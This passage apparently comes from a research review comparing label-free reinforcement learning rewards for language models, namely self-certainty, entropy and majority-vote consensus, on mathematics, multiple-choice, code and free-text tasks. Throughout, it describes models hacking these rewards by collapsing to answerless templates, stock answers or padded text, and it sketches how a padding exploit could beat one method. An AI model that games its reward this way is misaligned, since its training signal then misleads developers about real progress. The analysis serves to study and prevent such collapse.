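He and colleagues propose the "Model Collapse Step" as a quick test of how well a model suits reinforcement learning. It is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent during training on majority votes. Across seven models, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, it ranged from step 14 to step 195, and models that collapsed later gained more from training with ground-truth rewards. Reward accuracy compares each reward with the reference answer, so a developer without labels needs other signs of collapse, even though He and colleagues describe the measure as label-free.

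A certainty reward can rise while accuracy collapses. In Lu and colleagues' run on Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 as accuracy fell from its peak to zero. Entropy is more informative, but no single threshold works for every model. In the same run, entropy was 0.096 nats at peak accuracy and 0.028 after the collapse. Joarder and colleagues report values between 0.03 and 0.17 for their collapsed Qwen2.5-1.5B, a range that includes the peak-accuracy value from Lu and colleagues' run.

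The trend in entropy may be a better signal of when to stop training. In Joarder and colleagues' self-certainty run, entropy had fallen to 0.08 nats by step 60, when MATH-500 accuracy peaked, so stopping there would have lost almost no accuracy. But that is only one run, and early in training entropy can also fall because a base model has stopped writing gibberish.

Response length is worth tracking for both increases and decreases. Self-certainty produced 100-token templates in one study and long, repetitive checking in another, and the frozen-scorer exploit first showed up as a jump in length. The share of responses with a readable final answer is also useful, because the collapsed template never contains one. Word frequency is less sensitive. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the most frequent word's share of a typical response rose only from 9.1 percent at Intuitor's best checkpoint to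 11.5 percent at the last.

Entropy can be a misleading signal under consensus rewards. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster under the vote than under ground-truth rewards, but in Joarder and colleagues' runs, it rose after the collapse. A drop from 71.8 percent to zero within 20 steps also leaves little time to react, so infrequent checks could miss the turning point.

The most direct check is to compare final answers across different questions. The vote-counting program already extracts these answers, so it can also record how often the most common one appears in the whole batch. Some repetition is normal, especially with the *DAPO* questions, whose answers are all integers. A sharp increase from the start of training would suggest that the model has begun to give a stock answer. A stable mix of answers does not prove that training is going well, as Ding's results with small networks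 showed. Reading a few responses to unrelated questions side by side would reveal some failures that the counts miss, including a template with no answer and an unrequested second problem.

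## Which tasks each reward can be used for

A certainty reward needs only text and the model's next-token probabilities, which the training program computes anyway. It can therefore score a proof, a program or a letter as easily as the answer to an arithmetic problem, though the score may have little to do with the quality of the text.

Answer-level consensus has more requirements than token-level certainty. A program has to find the final answer in each rollout and decide which answers are equivalent, and enough rollouts have to reach an answer for their agreement to be informative. In their EMPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 base models answered too inconsistently for training to converge, so they started from instruction-tuned versions. The question should also have only one correct answer. If a question asks for any prime above 100, and three of eight rollouts give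 101 while the others give five different primes, a majority vote penalises five correct answers.

### Short answers and multiple choice

Mathematics questions with short answers suit both kinds of reward. Software can recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, and the correct answer is usually unique. Using such an equivalence test, EMPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7 to 48.1 percent, compared with 46.8 for ground-truth rewards. Consensus on the final answer cannot distinguish sound proofs from unsound ones, because every rollout ends with the statement it had to prove.

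Multiple-choice answers are easy to extract and compare, but they often agree by chance. If a model guesses at random in eight rollouts, the most common letter gets 44 percent of the votes on average with four options and 30 percent with ten. On an open question, the eight guesses could all be different, and each would then get only 12.5 percent. Wrong answers are also more likely to match each other when there are few options, so more of them earn a reward when the vote is wrong.

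A short list of options limits how far accuracy can fall. A model that always writes C is right about a quarter of the time with four options and a tenth of the time with ten, while a model that gives the same number to every open question gets almost nothing right. But always writing C still earns the full consensus reward, and a model may learn to do this more easily than it learns to repeat one number. If worked solutions to a question split evenly between the options, writing C by default in a few percent of responses is enough to make C the most likely answer.

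Joarder and colleagues argue that the stock-answer exploit requires an unlimited set of possible answers. Their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on cluster share and self-certainty together. By step 340, the model had kept 64 percent of its peak accuracy on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, but only 1.6 percent on GSM8K and 4.5 percent on MATH-500. However, the model trained only on open MATH questions, so the result shows how a damaged model performs on multiple-choice questions, not what happens when a model trains on them.

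The answer options did not protect every model either. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell below random guessing on MMLU-Pro when trained with self-certainty alone. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by contrast, self-certainty matched a stabilised version of the combined reward on MMLU-Pro, though it finished 18.6 points behind on GSM8K.

Prabhudesai and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they trained on GPQA's multiple-choice questions. Majority vote and self-certainty did about as well as a random reward, and token entropy did about two points better. Zuo and colleagues' model, trained with a majority-vote reward, lost a little accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. These results give little reason to expect a majority vote or self-certainty to help much on such questions.

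### Certainty rewards on code

Intuitor's transfer from mathematics to code suggested that certainty might work well on programs. Jin and colleagues tested this by training directly on 6,753 competition programming problems with four rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, log-probability and the top-two gap. They computed their ground-truth reward by running each program against test cases. They did not try a consensus reward because program equivalence is hard to define without running the programs.

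The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already writes long chains of reasoning. On LiveCodeBench v5 problems from August 2024 to February 2025, training with token entropy as the reward reached 16.6 percent at step 30, and training with log-probability reached 15.1 percent at step 50. Ground-truth training reached 15.4 percent at step 100. The token-entropy score comes from that run's best checkpoint and the ground-truth score from a late one, and another ground-truth run, with 12 rollouts instead of 16, peaked at 16.1 percent, so the early lead for token entropy is too small to mean much.

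Part of the early gain may have come from more responses finishing within the token limit. Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens near the start, and the limit was 8,192, so many were probably cut off. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit for evaluation, ground-truth training scored 17.9 percent at step 80, compared with 14.7 percent for log-probability and 14.0 percent for token entropy.

Performance in the certainty runs then declined. According to the main text, responses under all four rewards shrank to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100, compared with about 5,300 under ground-truth rewards. Words associated with reasoning appeared less than half as often, and repetition increased. Self-certainty performed worst, falling to 9.3 percent by step 200.

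The paper's appendix gives a different account of the default runs. With 16 rollouts, responses under token entropy, log-probability and the top-two gap grew to about 8,000 tokens, and accuracy settled between 13.3 and 13.9 percent. Responses under these rewards became shorter when a run used 8 or 12 rollouts, a temperature of 0.8 or 1.2, or a KL penalty. Self-certainty is the only reward for which both accounts report shorter responses in the default run.

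Jin and colleagues also checked whether certainty still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones after 105 training steps. They sampled eight responses per problem and calculated the rank-biserial correlation, which equals twice the AUROC minus one, so 0 means chance performance. All four certainty measures separated correct from incorrect programs better in the model trained on ground truth than in the one trained on self-certainty. Self-certainty training had made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, and their scores overlapped more as a result. The Intuitor team had found the opposite on MATH-500, after a shorter run. Both tests compare responses to different problems, which is a weakness.

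A developer might still use certainty as a label-free first stage before training on test cases. To test this, Jin and colleagues gave checkpoints from the certainty runs 40 steps each of ground-truth training. The table shows the resulting accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, in percent.

| First-stage reward | Starting from step 50 | Starting from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
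| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Top-two gap | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Log-probability | 14.3 | 13.9, then 12.9 |

None of these runs beat the 15.4 percent from ground-truth training alone. Jin and colleagues conclude that late checkpoints are damaged beyond recovery. This fits the self-certainty results but not the token entropy results, where starting from the later checkpoint lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Switching early could still reduce the number of test cases needed, but only if 40 steps of ground-truth training would have achieved less without the first stage.

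Training on the test problems themselves slowed the decline in accuracy but did not stop it. Over 136 steps of training on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, accuracy on those problems fell from 16 to 10 percent with self-certainty as the reward and stayed near 14 percent with token entropy.

Results on other models varied more than the main experiment suggests. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v5, in percent.

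| Model | Ground truth | Best certainty reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a longer training limit | 18.5 | 14.5 (top-two gap) | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 (top-two gap) | 15.5 |

On the smallest model, the best certainty reward did no better than a random one. On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty beat ground truth by 6.9 points and kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can benefit from certainty rewards without severe collapse, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit. On LiveCodeBench v6, which covers the following three months, Qwen3-4B scored about the same with self-certainty (26.3 percent) as with ground truth (26.5 percent). It may have seen more of the older problems in pretraining. Repeating the run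 with several random seeds would show whether the 6.9-point lead was due to chance.

### Agreement between programs

Two correct programs can look very different, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. In practice, they can be compared by running them on the same inputs, which is how *Semantic Voting* (2026) chooses among finished programs. For each input, it records the result (with decimals rounded to six places), the type of error, or a timeout. Two programs belong to the same cluster only if their records match on every input. The method prefers clusters in which every run succeeded, because programs that all crash in the same way would otherwise count as agreeing.

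Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Majority Voting for Code Generation* that such a strict rule is brittle, because a single edge case can separate two otherwise identical programs. One of their alternatives takes the most common output for each input and rewards the programs that match all of these outputs. But sometimes no program matches them all. If three programs give the outputs AAB, ABA and BAA on three inputs, the target is AAA and none of them earns a reward.

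Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench v6 with consensus rewards, running the programs on the benchmark's test inputs but hiding the correct outputs. Accuracy rose from 30.8 to 36.9 percent. In a separate run trained on half of the problems, accuracy on the other half rose from 31.6 to 34.5 percent, a gain smaller than the standard error of either score. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9 to 45.0 percent, as expected from sharpening. The researchers also found that wrong programs often agreed with one another, so fewer of them correctly received a reward of 0 than wrong answers in mathematics, which tend to differ from one another.

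A new coding problem may come without test inputs. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write ten inputs per problem, and they add any examples from the problem statement. A program's reward is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output. On LiveCodeBench, this reward had an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen3-4B. Of the programs that gave the most common output on every input, 44 percent were still wrong, compared with 92 percent of those that did so on at most half the inputs.

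Xu and colleagues conclude that agreement is better at identifying bad programs than at confirming good ones. Much of that asymmetry arises because most programs are wrong to begin with. The untrained model solves 26 percent of problems, so the odds that a program is correct start at about 0.35. If the programs came from that model, full agreement multiplies those odds by about 3.6 and low agreement divides them by about 4, so the evidence is about equally strong in both directions.

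Standard GRPO with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 only from 26.0 to 27.8 percent and lowered its pass@16 from 34.4 to 30.9 percent. Rewarding programs that passed the problem's public tests raised pass@1 to 33.8 percent. A modified method that penalises low-agreement programs, never rewards high-agreement ones and limits entropy did best, reaching 36.7 percent pass@1 and 46.3 percent pass@16. Launer and colleagues' larger gain from standard training may be partly due to better inputs, although they also used a different version of the model and more rollouts.

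*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests. Each test includes an expected output, which can be wrong. For each problem, the model samples eight programs and eight tests, and a selection rule searches for a set of programs and tests that are consistent with one another. Programs in that set earn a reward. Tests earn a reward for accepting a selected program and for rejecting deliberately broken copies of it, which discourages tests that any program would pass.

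All twelve runs, which paired three models with four selection rules, improved on the untrained model's average over four coding benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rose from 34.7 to 39.8 percent with the best rule and to between 35.1 and 36.3 percent with the others. A developer without labels would not know which rule to choose. Training only the program writer on self-written tests lowered the average to between 31.1 and 32.9 percent, probably because weak tests let wrong programs pass.

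Consensus can therefore improve code models, as certainty can, but these four training studies don't include a direct comparison. Jin and colleagues used only certainty rewards, and the other three studies used only forms of agreement.

### When free-text answers mean the same thing

For answers in words, EMPO uses mutual entailment, grouping two answers together if each implies the other. With a one-way test, a vague answer could join the cluster of every specific answer that implies it. For example, "carbon dioxide" implies "a gas", but not the reverse.

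Zhang and colleagues use a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. Their published procedure compares each new answer with the first member of each existing cluster and adds it to the first cluster that matches. It compares each pair only once, with one answer presented as the reference and the other as a student's attempt, so the result can depend on the order of the answers. The model learned to compare answers through supervised training. It is not used to decide which answer is correct, but the reward still depends on an outside model.

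Errors in the equivalence test distort the reward, as an invented example shows. A model is asked in eight rollouts to name the gas that plants absorb for photosynthesis. It answers "carbon dioxide" in two, "CO₂" in two, "carbon monoxide" in three and "oxygen" in one. A strict test compares the exact text. A loose test correctly matches "CO₂" with "carbon dioxide", but also treats "carbon monoxide" as equivalent because the wording is similar. The table gives the GRPO advantages when cluster share is the reward.

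| Answer | Accurate test | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (2) | +0.77 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| CO₂ (2) | +0.77 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Carbon monoxide (3) | −0.26 | +1.13 | +0.38 |
| Oxygen (1) | −2.32 | −1.89 | −2.65 |

The strict test splits the correct answers into two small clusters, so the wrong answer gets the highest reward. The loose test rewards right and wrong answers equally. A strict test may do less harm as training continues if the model settles on one way of writing each answer. A loose test is easier to exploit, because the model can learn wording that the test matches with almost anything. When Zhang and colleagues first used a weaker model with 300 million parameters to compare answers in EMPO, reward hacking was frequent. They do not say whether that model was too strict or too loose.

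For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from physics, economics, social science and other fields. They dropped questions that asked for proofs and kept only those with a reference answer of at most 128 characters, so the answer key helped to choose the training set even though it played no part in the reward. They then tested the models on MMLU-Pro, with these results in percent:

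| Model | Untrained | Untrained, five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, worked examples in the prompt produced 14.7 points of the 18-point gain without any training. EMPO beat that prompt by 3.3 points for this model and by 7.4 for the largest, but had no advantage for the smallest. Because the test was multiple choice, it shows that training on free-form questions can improve performance on multiple-choice questions, but it did not measure how accurate the free-form answers became.

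Consensus works less well for longer writing. Two good essays on the same subject rarely imply each other, so each would form its own cluster and all the rewards would be equal, leaving GRPO with no learning signal. Launer and colleagues describe a substitute that converts each response to a vector and scores it by its average similarity to the others. This always gives a score, but it favours typical responses over unusually good ones.

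Certainty can be used to score long text, though it favours predictable prose. A model trained with Intuitor improved on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following, but it had trained on mathematics, and ground-truth training on the same questions helped almost as much. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether certainty can be used to train a model on open-ended writing.

### Long agent tasks

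An agent that repairs a software project may read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Jin and colleagues suggest that certainty could filter such attempts or give feedback on intermediate steps, which would be useful where tests are scarce. But they tested only self-contained programming problems, and they describe the evidence on code agents as limited. An agent could also raise its average certainty by running more routine commands, because these are easy to predict.

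For whole software projects, consensus would require several complete attempts at each task and a way to compare the results, such as by running the same commands in each. Xu and colleagues expect their method to extend to any code that a program can run and check, but they did not test whole projects because of the computing and engineering required.

| Task | Token-level certainty | Answer-level consensus |
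|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with short answers | Tested: early gains, often followed by decline | Tested: usually slightly larger gains, but collapse in some long runs |
| Multiple choice | Tested on GPQA: self-certainty no better than a random reward, token entropy slightly better | Tested on GPQA: about level with a random reward |
| Self-contained programs | Tested by Jin and colleagues: mostly below ground truth, above it on one benchmark with Qwen3-4B | Tested by Launer and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues: gains of 0.4 to 6.1 points with standard training |
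| Free-form answers | Tested only for transfer from mathematics, by the Intuitor team | Tested by Zhang and colleagues, but scored on multiple choice |
| Long agent tasks | Proposed but not tested by Jin and colleagues | Not tested by Xu and colleagues |

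## Training on both signals or on a repaired one

Models trained on self-certainty tend to write short templates or padding, and models trained on consensus tend to settle on a stock answer. If the two rewards fail for different reasons, text that exploits one should score badly on the other, and training on both should keep working longer than training on either alone. Some researchers have tested this by adding the two rewards. Others keep one reward and try to block its known exploits, often using the other signal.

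He et al. found that sampling 16 or more rollouts per question made models trained on a majority vote collapse sooner but barely affected those trained on self-certainty. This was an early hint that the two signals differ, but token entropy, log-probability and raw sequence probability behaved like the vote, so the runs did not split by whether the reward measured certainty or consensus.

### Adding cluster share to self-certainty

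Joarder and colleagues average the advantages from cluster share and self-certainty, after normalising each reward separately so that self-certainty does not dominate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy at step 280 was 67.2 percent with separate normalisation, compared with 46.5 percent when they normalised the sum of the raw rewards. (Both of those runs also used the penalty described below.)

Without an extra penalty, combining the rewards delayed collapse but did not prevent it. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 65 and 73 percent through step 200, then fell to 56.6 percent at step 240 and 1.1 percent at step 260. Both single-reward models had reached zero by step 200. By the end of the combined run, the model was producing short templates, much like the model trained on self-certainty alone.

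For example, in a hypothetical group of seven rollouts, six are the same kind of template, with high certainty and no answer, and the seventh works through the problem with lower certainty. The seventh has the only readable answer, so it gets an advantage of +2.45 from cluster share. It also gets −2.45 from self-certainty, and with equal weights the two cancel. If all seven rollouts are templates, cluster share produces no gradient, but small differences in certainty still do. A template that ended in a stock answer would be even harder to stop, because both rewards would reinforce it.

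### A penalty on two percent of the tokens

The most stable runs added a penalty called KL-Cov. For each token $y_i$ in a batch, the program multiplies two deviations from the batch average, one for the token's log-probability and one for the advantage of its rollout:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i) = \left(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\right)\left(A_i-\bar A\right)$$

The 2 percent of tokens with the highest values receive a penalty of $\beta_{\mathrm{cov}}|\log\rho|$, where $\rho$ is again the token's new probability divided by its old one. The usual clipping does not apply to these tokens.

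The formula mostly selects unlikely tokens in below-average rollouts, because a log-probability cannot rise above 0 but can fall far below it. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is 0. A nearly certain token in a rollout with an advantage of +1 scores 0.3. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a rollout with an advantage of −1 scores 4.3. Training would reduce entropy by making the second token even less likely, and the penalty counteracts this.

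The table shows GSM8K accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent.

| Reward | KL-Cov | Peak | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | No | 72.9 | 22.4 at step 160, 0 from step 200 |
| Self-certainty | Yes | 72.6 | 46.2 at step 160, below 1 after step 200 |
| Cluster share | No | 75.0 | 0 from step 140 |
| Both | No | 73.2 | 56.6 at step 240, 1.1 from step 260 |
| Both | Yes | 73.0 | 64.9 at step 340 |

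At step 340, the model trained with both rewards and the penalty kept 88.9 percent of its peak accuracy, while the model trained with Intuitor kept none. The method also worked on larger models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.5 percent at step 240, compared with 91.7 percent with ground-truth rewards. On Qwen2.5-3B, the combination without KL-Cov still scored 80.4 percent on GSM8K at step 340, but its MATH-500 score had dropped from 64.6 to 47.4 percent. Adding KL-Cov kept the MATH-500 score at 62.2 percent.

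These results fit the idea that each signal makes the other harder to exploit, but other explanations remain possible. The component ablation has no run that combines cluster share and KL-Cov without self-certainty, so self-certainty may not be needed. The combined reward also includes a small bonus for a boxed answer, which Intuitor lacks. Intuitor's collapsed templates never contained an answer, so that bonus alone might have prevented them. Averaging the rewards also halves the weight on each, which could delay either exploit even if the other reward carried no information. Pairing each reward with random noise would test this. Cluster share alone had the best single checkpoint, so the combination did not raise peak performance, but it gives a developer without labels more time to stop training before the model exploits the reward.

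It is also unclear how much the penalty matters. Joarder and colleagues tried strengths of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1, and all three runs stayed stable through step 280, which they take as a sign of robustness. But at 0.0005, the penalty's gradient on a selected token is about 2,000 times smaller than that of the main term when the advantage is 1. A penalty that weak is very unlikely to have prevented the collapse by itself. The missing clipping may matter more, or the run without KL-Cov may have been unlucky. Each configuration had only one run, though three stable runs at different strengths are less likely to be luck. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) notes that even for a single problem, it is unclear which penalties or bonuses keep a model's answers spread out, and how strong they must be.

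### Comparing certainty band by band

Lu and colleagues try to repair self-certainty without using answers. They first trained separate models on the average certainty of different bands of tokens. Rewarding the most certain tenth of each response gave fast early gains followed by a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth kept more of the gain and ended at about 60 percent validation accuracy.

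Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares responses across the whole range:

1. Sort each response's tokens from most to least certain.
2. Place ten windows of 100 tokens at even intervals along the ranking and average the certainty in each.
3. Count a win for one response over another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to responses that beat at least three quarters of their peers, and 0 to the rest.

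The program excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens from both the comparison and the update. With eight eligible rollouts, a response earns the reward only if it beats at least six of the other seven, so at most three can earn it. Often none does, and the program skips the question.

The length limit blocks the 100-token template, and the window count stops a few extremely certain passages from deciding the result, but a model can still pad its responses. Suppose it adds 600 tokens to a response, all more certain than any already there. The ten windows now spread over a longer ranking, so each of the first nine covers tokens that are more certain than before, and the last covers the same hundred tokens. The padded response beats the original in nine windows and ties in one.

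That exploit did not visibly take over in the 115 steps of training on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, in percent. Lu and colleagues used labels to choose the best checkpoint for the other methods, but used the final checkpoint for SIF.

| Model | Intuitor | Majority vote | Ground truth | SIF, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 26.2 |
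| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.5 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.5 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 45.3 |

SIF's final checkpoint beat Intuitor's best on all three models, which is strong evidence that SIF delays the decline. Its lead over ground-truth rewards on the Qwen models is harder to explain. The length filter may have encouraged longer reasoning, which could help with any reward. Applying the filter to Intuitor did not reproduce SIF's gains, but Lu and colleagues did not try the filter with ground-truth rewards.

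The ablation of the windows was probably too short to show what they contribute. Over 40 steps of test-time training on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the windows and the length limit lowered average accuracy only from 47.2 to 46.8 percent. Without windows, certainty is averaged over the whole response, and with eight rollouts the three-quarters rule then rewards the two most certain responses, as did the variant of Intuitor that collapsed in Lu and colleagues' longer MATH run.

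Other test-time runs with SIF lasted 80 steps and used no labels to choose a checkpoint. Pass@1 and pass@8 rose on all seven benchmarks for two models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@1 rose by an average of 13.2 points and pass@8 by 4.8.

### Abstaining when the vote is weak

*What If Consensus Lies?* proposes Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), which aims to stop GRPO from amplifying the errors of weak majorities. SCRL rewards the top answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises an answer with less than 12.5 percent of the votes if the responses that give it have at least average token entropy for that question. The entropy condition is meant to spare rare answers that the model reached confidently, since some of them are right.

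Learning from unlikely answers seems to matter more than abstaining. With Qwen2.5-3B and 32 votes per question, SCRL scored 8.4 percent on AIME 2025 and 41.5 percent on AMC. Without the penalty for unlikely answers, the scores fell to 1.2 and 37.7 percent. Without the thresholds for the top answer, they were 3.9 and 41.8 percent. The AIME differences are only one or two questions, so the AMC results are better evidence.

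Across five benchmarks, SCRL beat plain TTRL by an average of 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 7.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the 7.7-point gain came from Minerva, a set of science problems on which the TTRL run broke down. Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL. Its answers varied widely, partly because it wrote equivalent answers in different forms, so SCRL often abstained and gave the model little to learn from.

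When SCRL abstains because the vote is too close, it can still train the model on certainty. It subtracts from the reward 0.1 times the amount by which an answer's average token entropy exceeds the question's average. Because GRPO removes the scale of the reward, this small term can become the whole signal. In the earlier invented group of eight, 12 had four votes, 15 had three and 9 had one. The lead is exactly 12.5 points, so SCRL abstains, and no answer is rare enough to penalise. If the average entropies are 0.30 nats for the 12s, 0.25 for the 15s and 0.35 for the 9, the rewards differ by at most 0.01, yet the advantages are −0.38, +1.13 and −1.89 respectively.

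A strong wrong majority also passes both thresholds, and, as Wang and colleagues showed, more votes would not expose it.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Tang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, use certainty to decide close votes. Their method, COMPASS, weights each response's vote by $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between the top two token probabilities over the response, so responses with a steadier gap count for more.

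These weights can change the outcome only when the vote is fairly close. The gap lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5 and every weight lies between 0.61 and 1. An answer with fewer than 61 percent of the leader's votes therefore cannot win. In one example from the paper, the correct answer (204) and a wrong answer (36) have three votes each, and the weights put the correct answer ahead by 2.46 to 2.41.

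COMPASS multiplies the answer reward by a credibility score, which is lower when the most confident response disagrees with the winning answer. This score is the same for every response to a question, so GRPO's normalisation would remove it if the answer reward were used alone. COMPASS also adds a second reward for large gaps in probability between the two most likely tokens, with extra weight on high-entropy steps. The credibility score therefore only changes how much the answer reward counts relative to the second reward. Once all the answers agree, only the second reward distinguishes the responses, and a model can raise it by writing predictable text.

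COMPASS scored slightly higher than TTRL in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on AIME 2024, where COMPASS scored 3.5 percent and TTRL scored 6.7. Tang and colleagues suggest that the small model's uncertainty reflected confusion, so rewarding decisive choices did not help. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AIME score was 15.8 percent with TTRL and 18.3 percent with COMPASS, a difference of less than one question.

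*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) provides a better controlled test, with three random seeds per setting. Training the same model on the same AIME questions with a plain vote gave a standard deviation across seeds of 5.5 points, more than twice COMPASS's gain. The CoRE method links responses that give the same answer. The links are stronger when the wording is similar and when the model assigned the responses a high average log-probability. The method then picks the answer from the group with the strongest mutual links.

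Averaged over six test sets and three mathematics models, the plain vote gained 19.9 points over the untrained models. Similarity alone gained 19.8, confidence alone 20.4, and the two together 21.6. *CoRE* explains why similarity alone adds so little. For eight correct responses to beat 24 that share a wrong answer, their links must be (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as strong. The similarity score runs only from 0.5 to 1, so it can make them at most twice as strong. Confidence can lower the threshold if the correct responses are the more confident ones, but it makes the error harder to overturn if the wrong responses are.

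Another confidence-weighted vote, from *Beyond Majority Voting*, did no better overall than a plain vote in Lu and colleagues' experiments. It scored 1.3 points lower on Llama, 0.1 lower on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.3 higher on Qwen3-1.7B. Certainty therefore seems to add a little information to a vote, but not enough to correct a large wrong majority.

### Voting across rephrased questions

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes its second signal from a rephrased question instead of token probabilities. The model answers both the original question and the rephrased version, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. This penalises wrong answers that depend on the exact wording. If the model's majority answer is 15 when a problem is about apples and 12 when the same problem is about coins, neither majority answer earns a reward. A wrong answer that wins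 the majority on both versions still earns the full reward, and a rephrasing that changes the problem gives both versions the wrong label.

A second version of the method takes the labels from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow those of the model being trained. If the model suddenly shifts towards a stock answer, it gets no reward for that answer until the teacher has made the same shift. The delay may also slow useful learning, since Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen starting model made the useful update much weaker than labels from the current model did.

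Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7 percent on GSM8K after training on MATH with rephrased questions, 92.4 percent after training with the slow teacher, and 89.8 percent after training with a plain vote. On MATH-500, the scores were 81.2, 80.8 and 79.8 percent, in the same order. On AIME 2024, the first two methods scored about a point lower than the plain vote.

None of these consensus repairs reliably blocks a stock answer that the model gives to every question. Such an answer wins the vote by a wide margin, can be written with high confidence in nearly identical words, and stays the same when the question is rephrased. A slow teacher only delays this collapse. These methods all judge one question at a time, but Ding traces this kind of collapse to parameters that many questions share. An outside checker can catch a wrong answer no matter how many rollouts agree on it. Ghimire and colleagues combine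 self-certainty with a separate model that judges the reasoning, and *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to decide whether to reward the majority answer. Neither method is therefore fully label-free.
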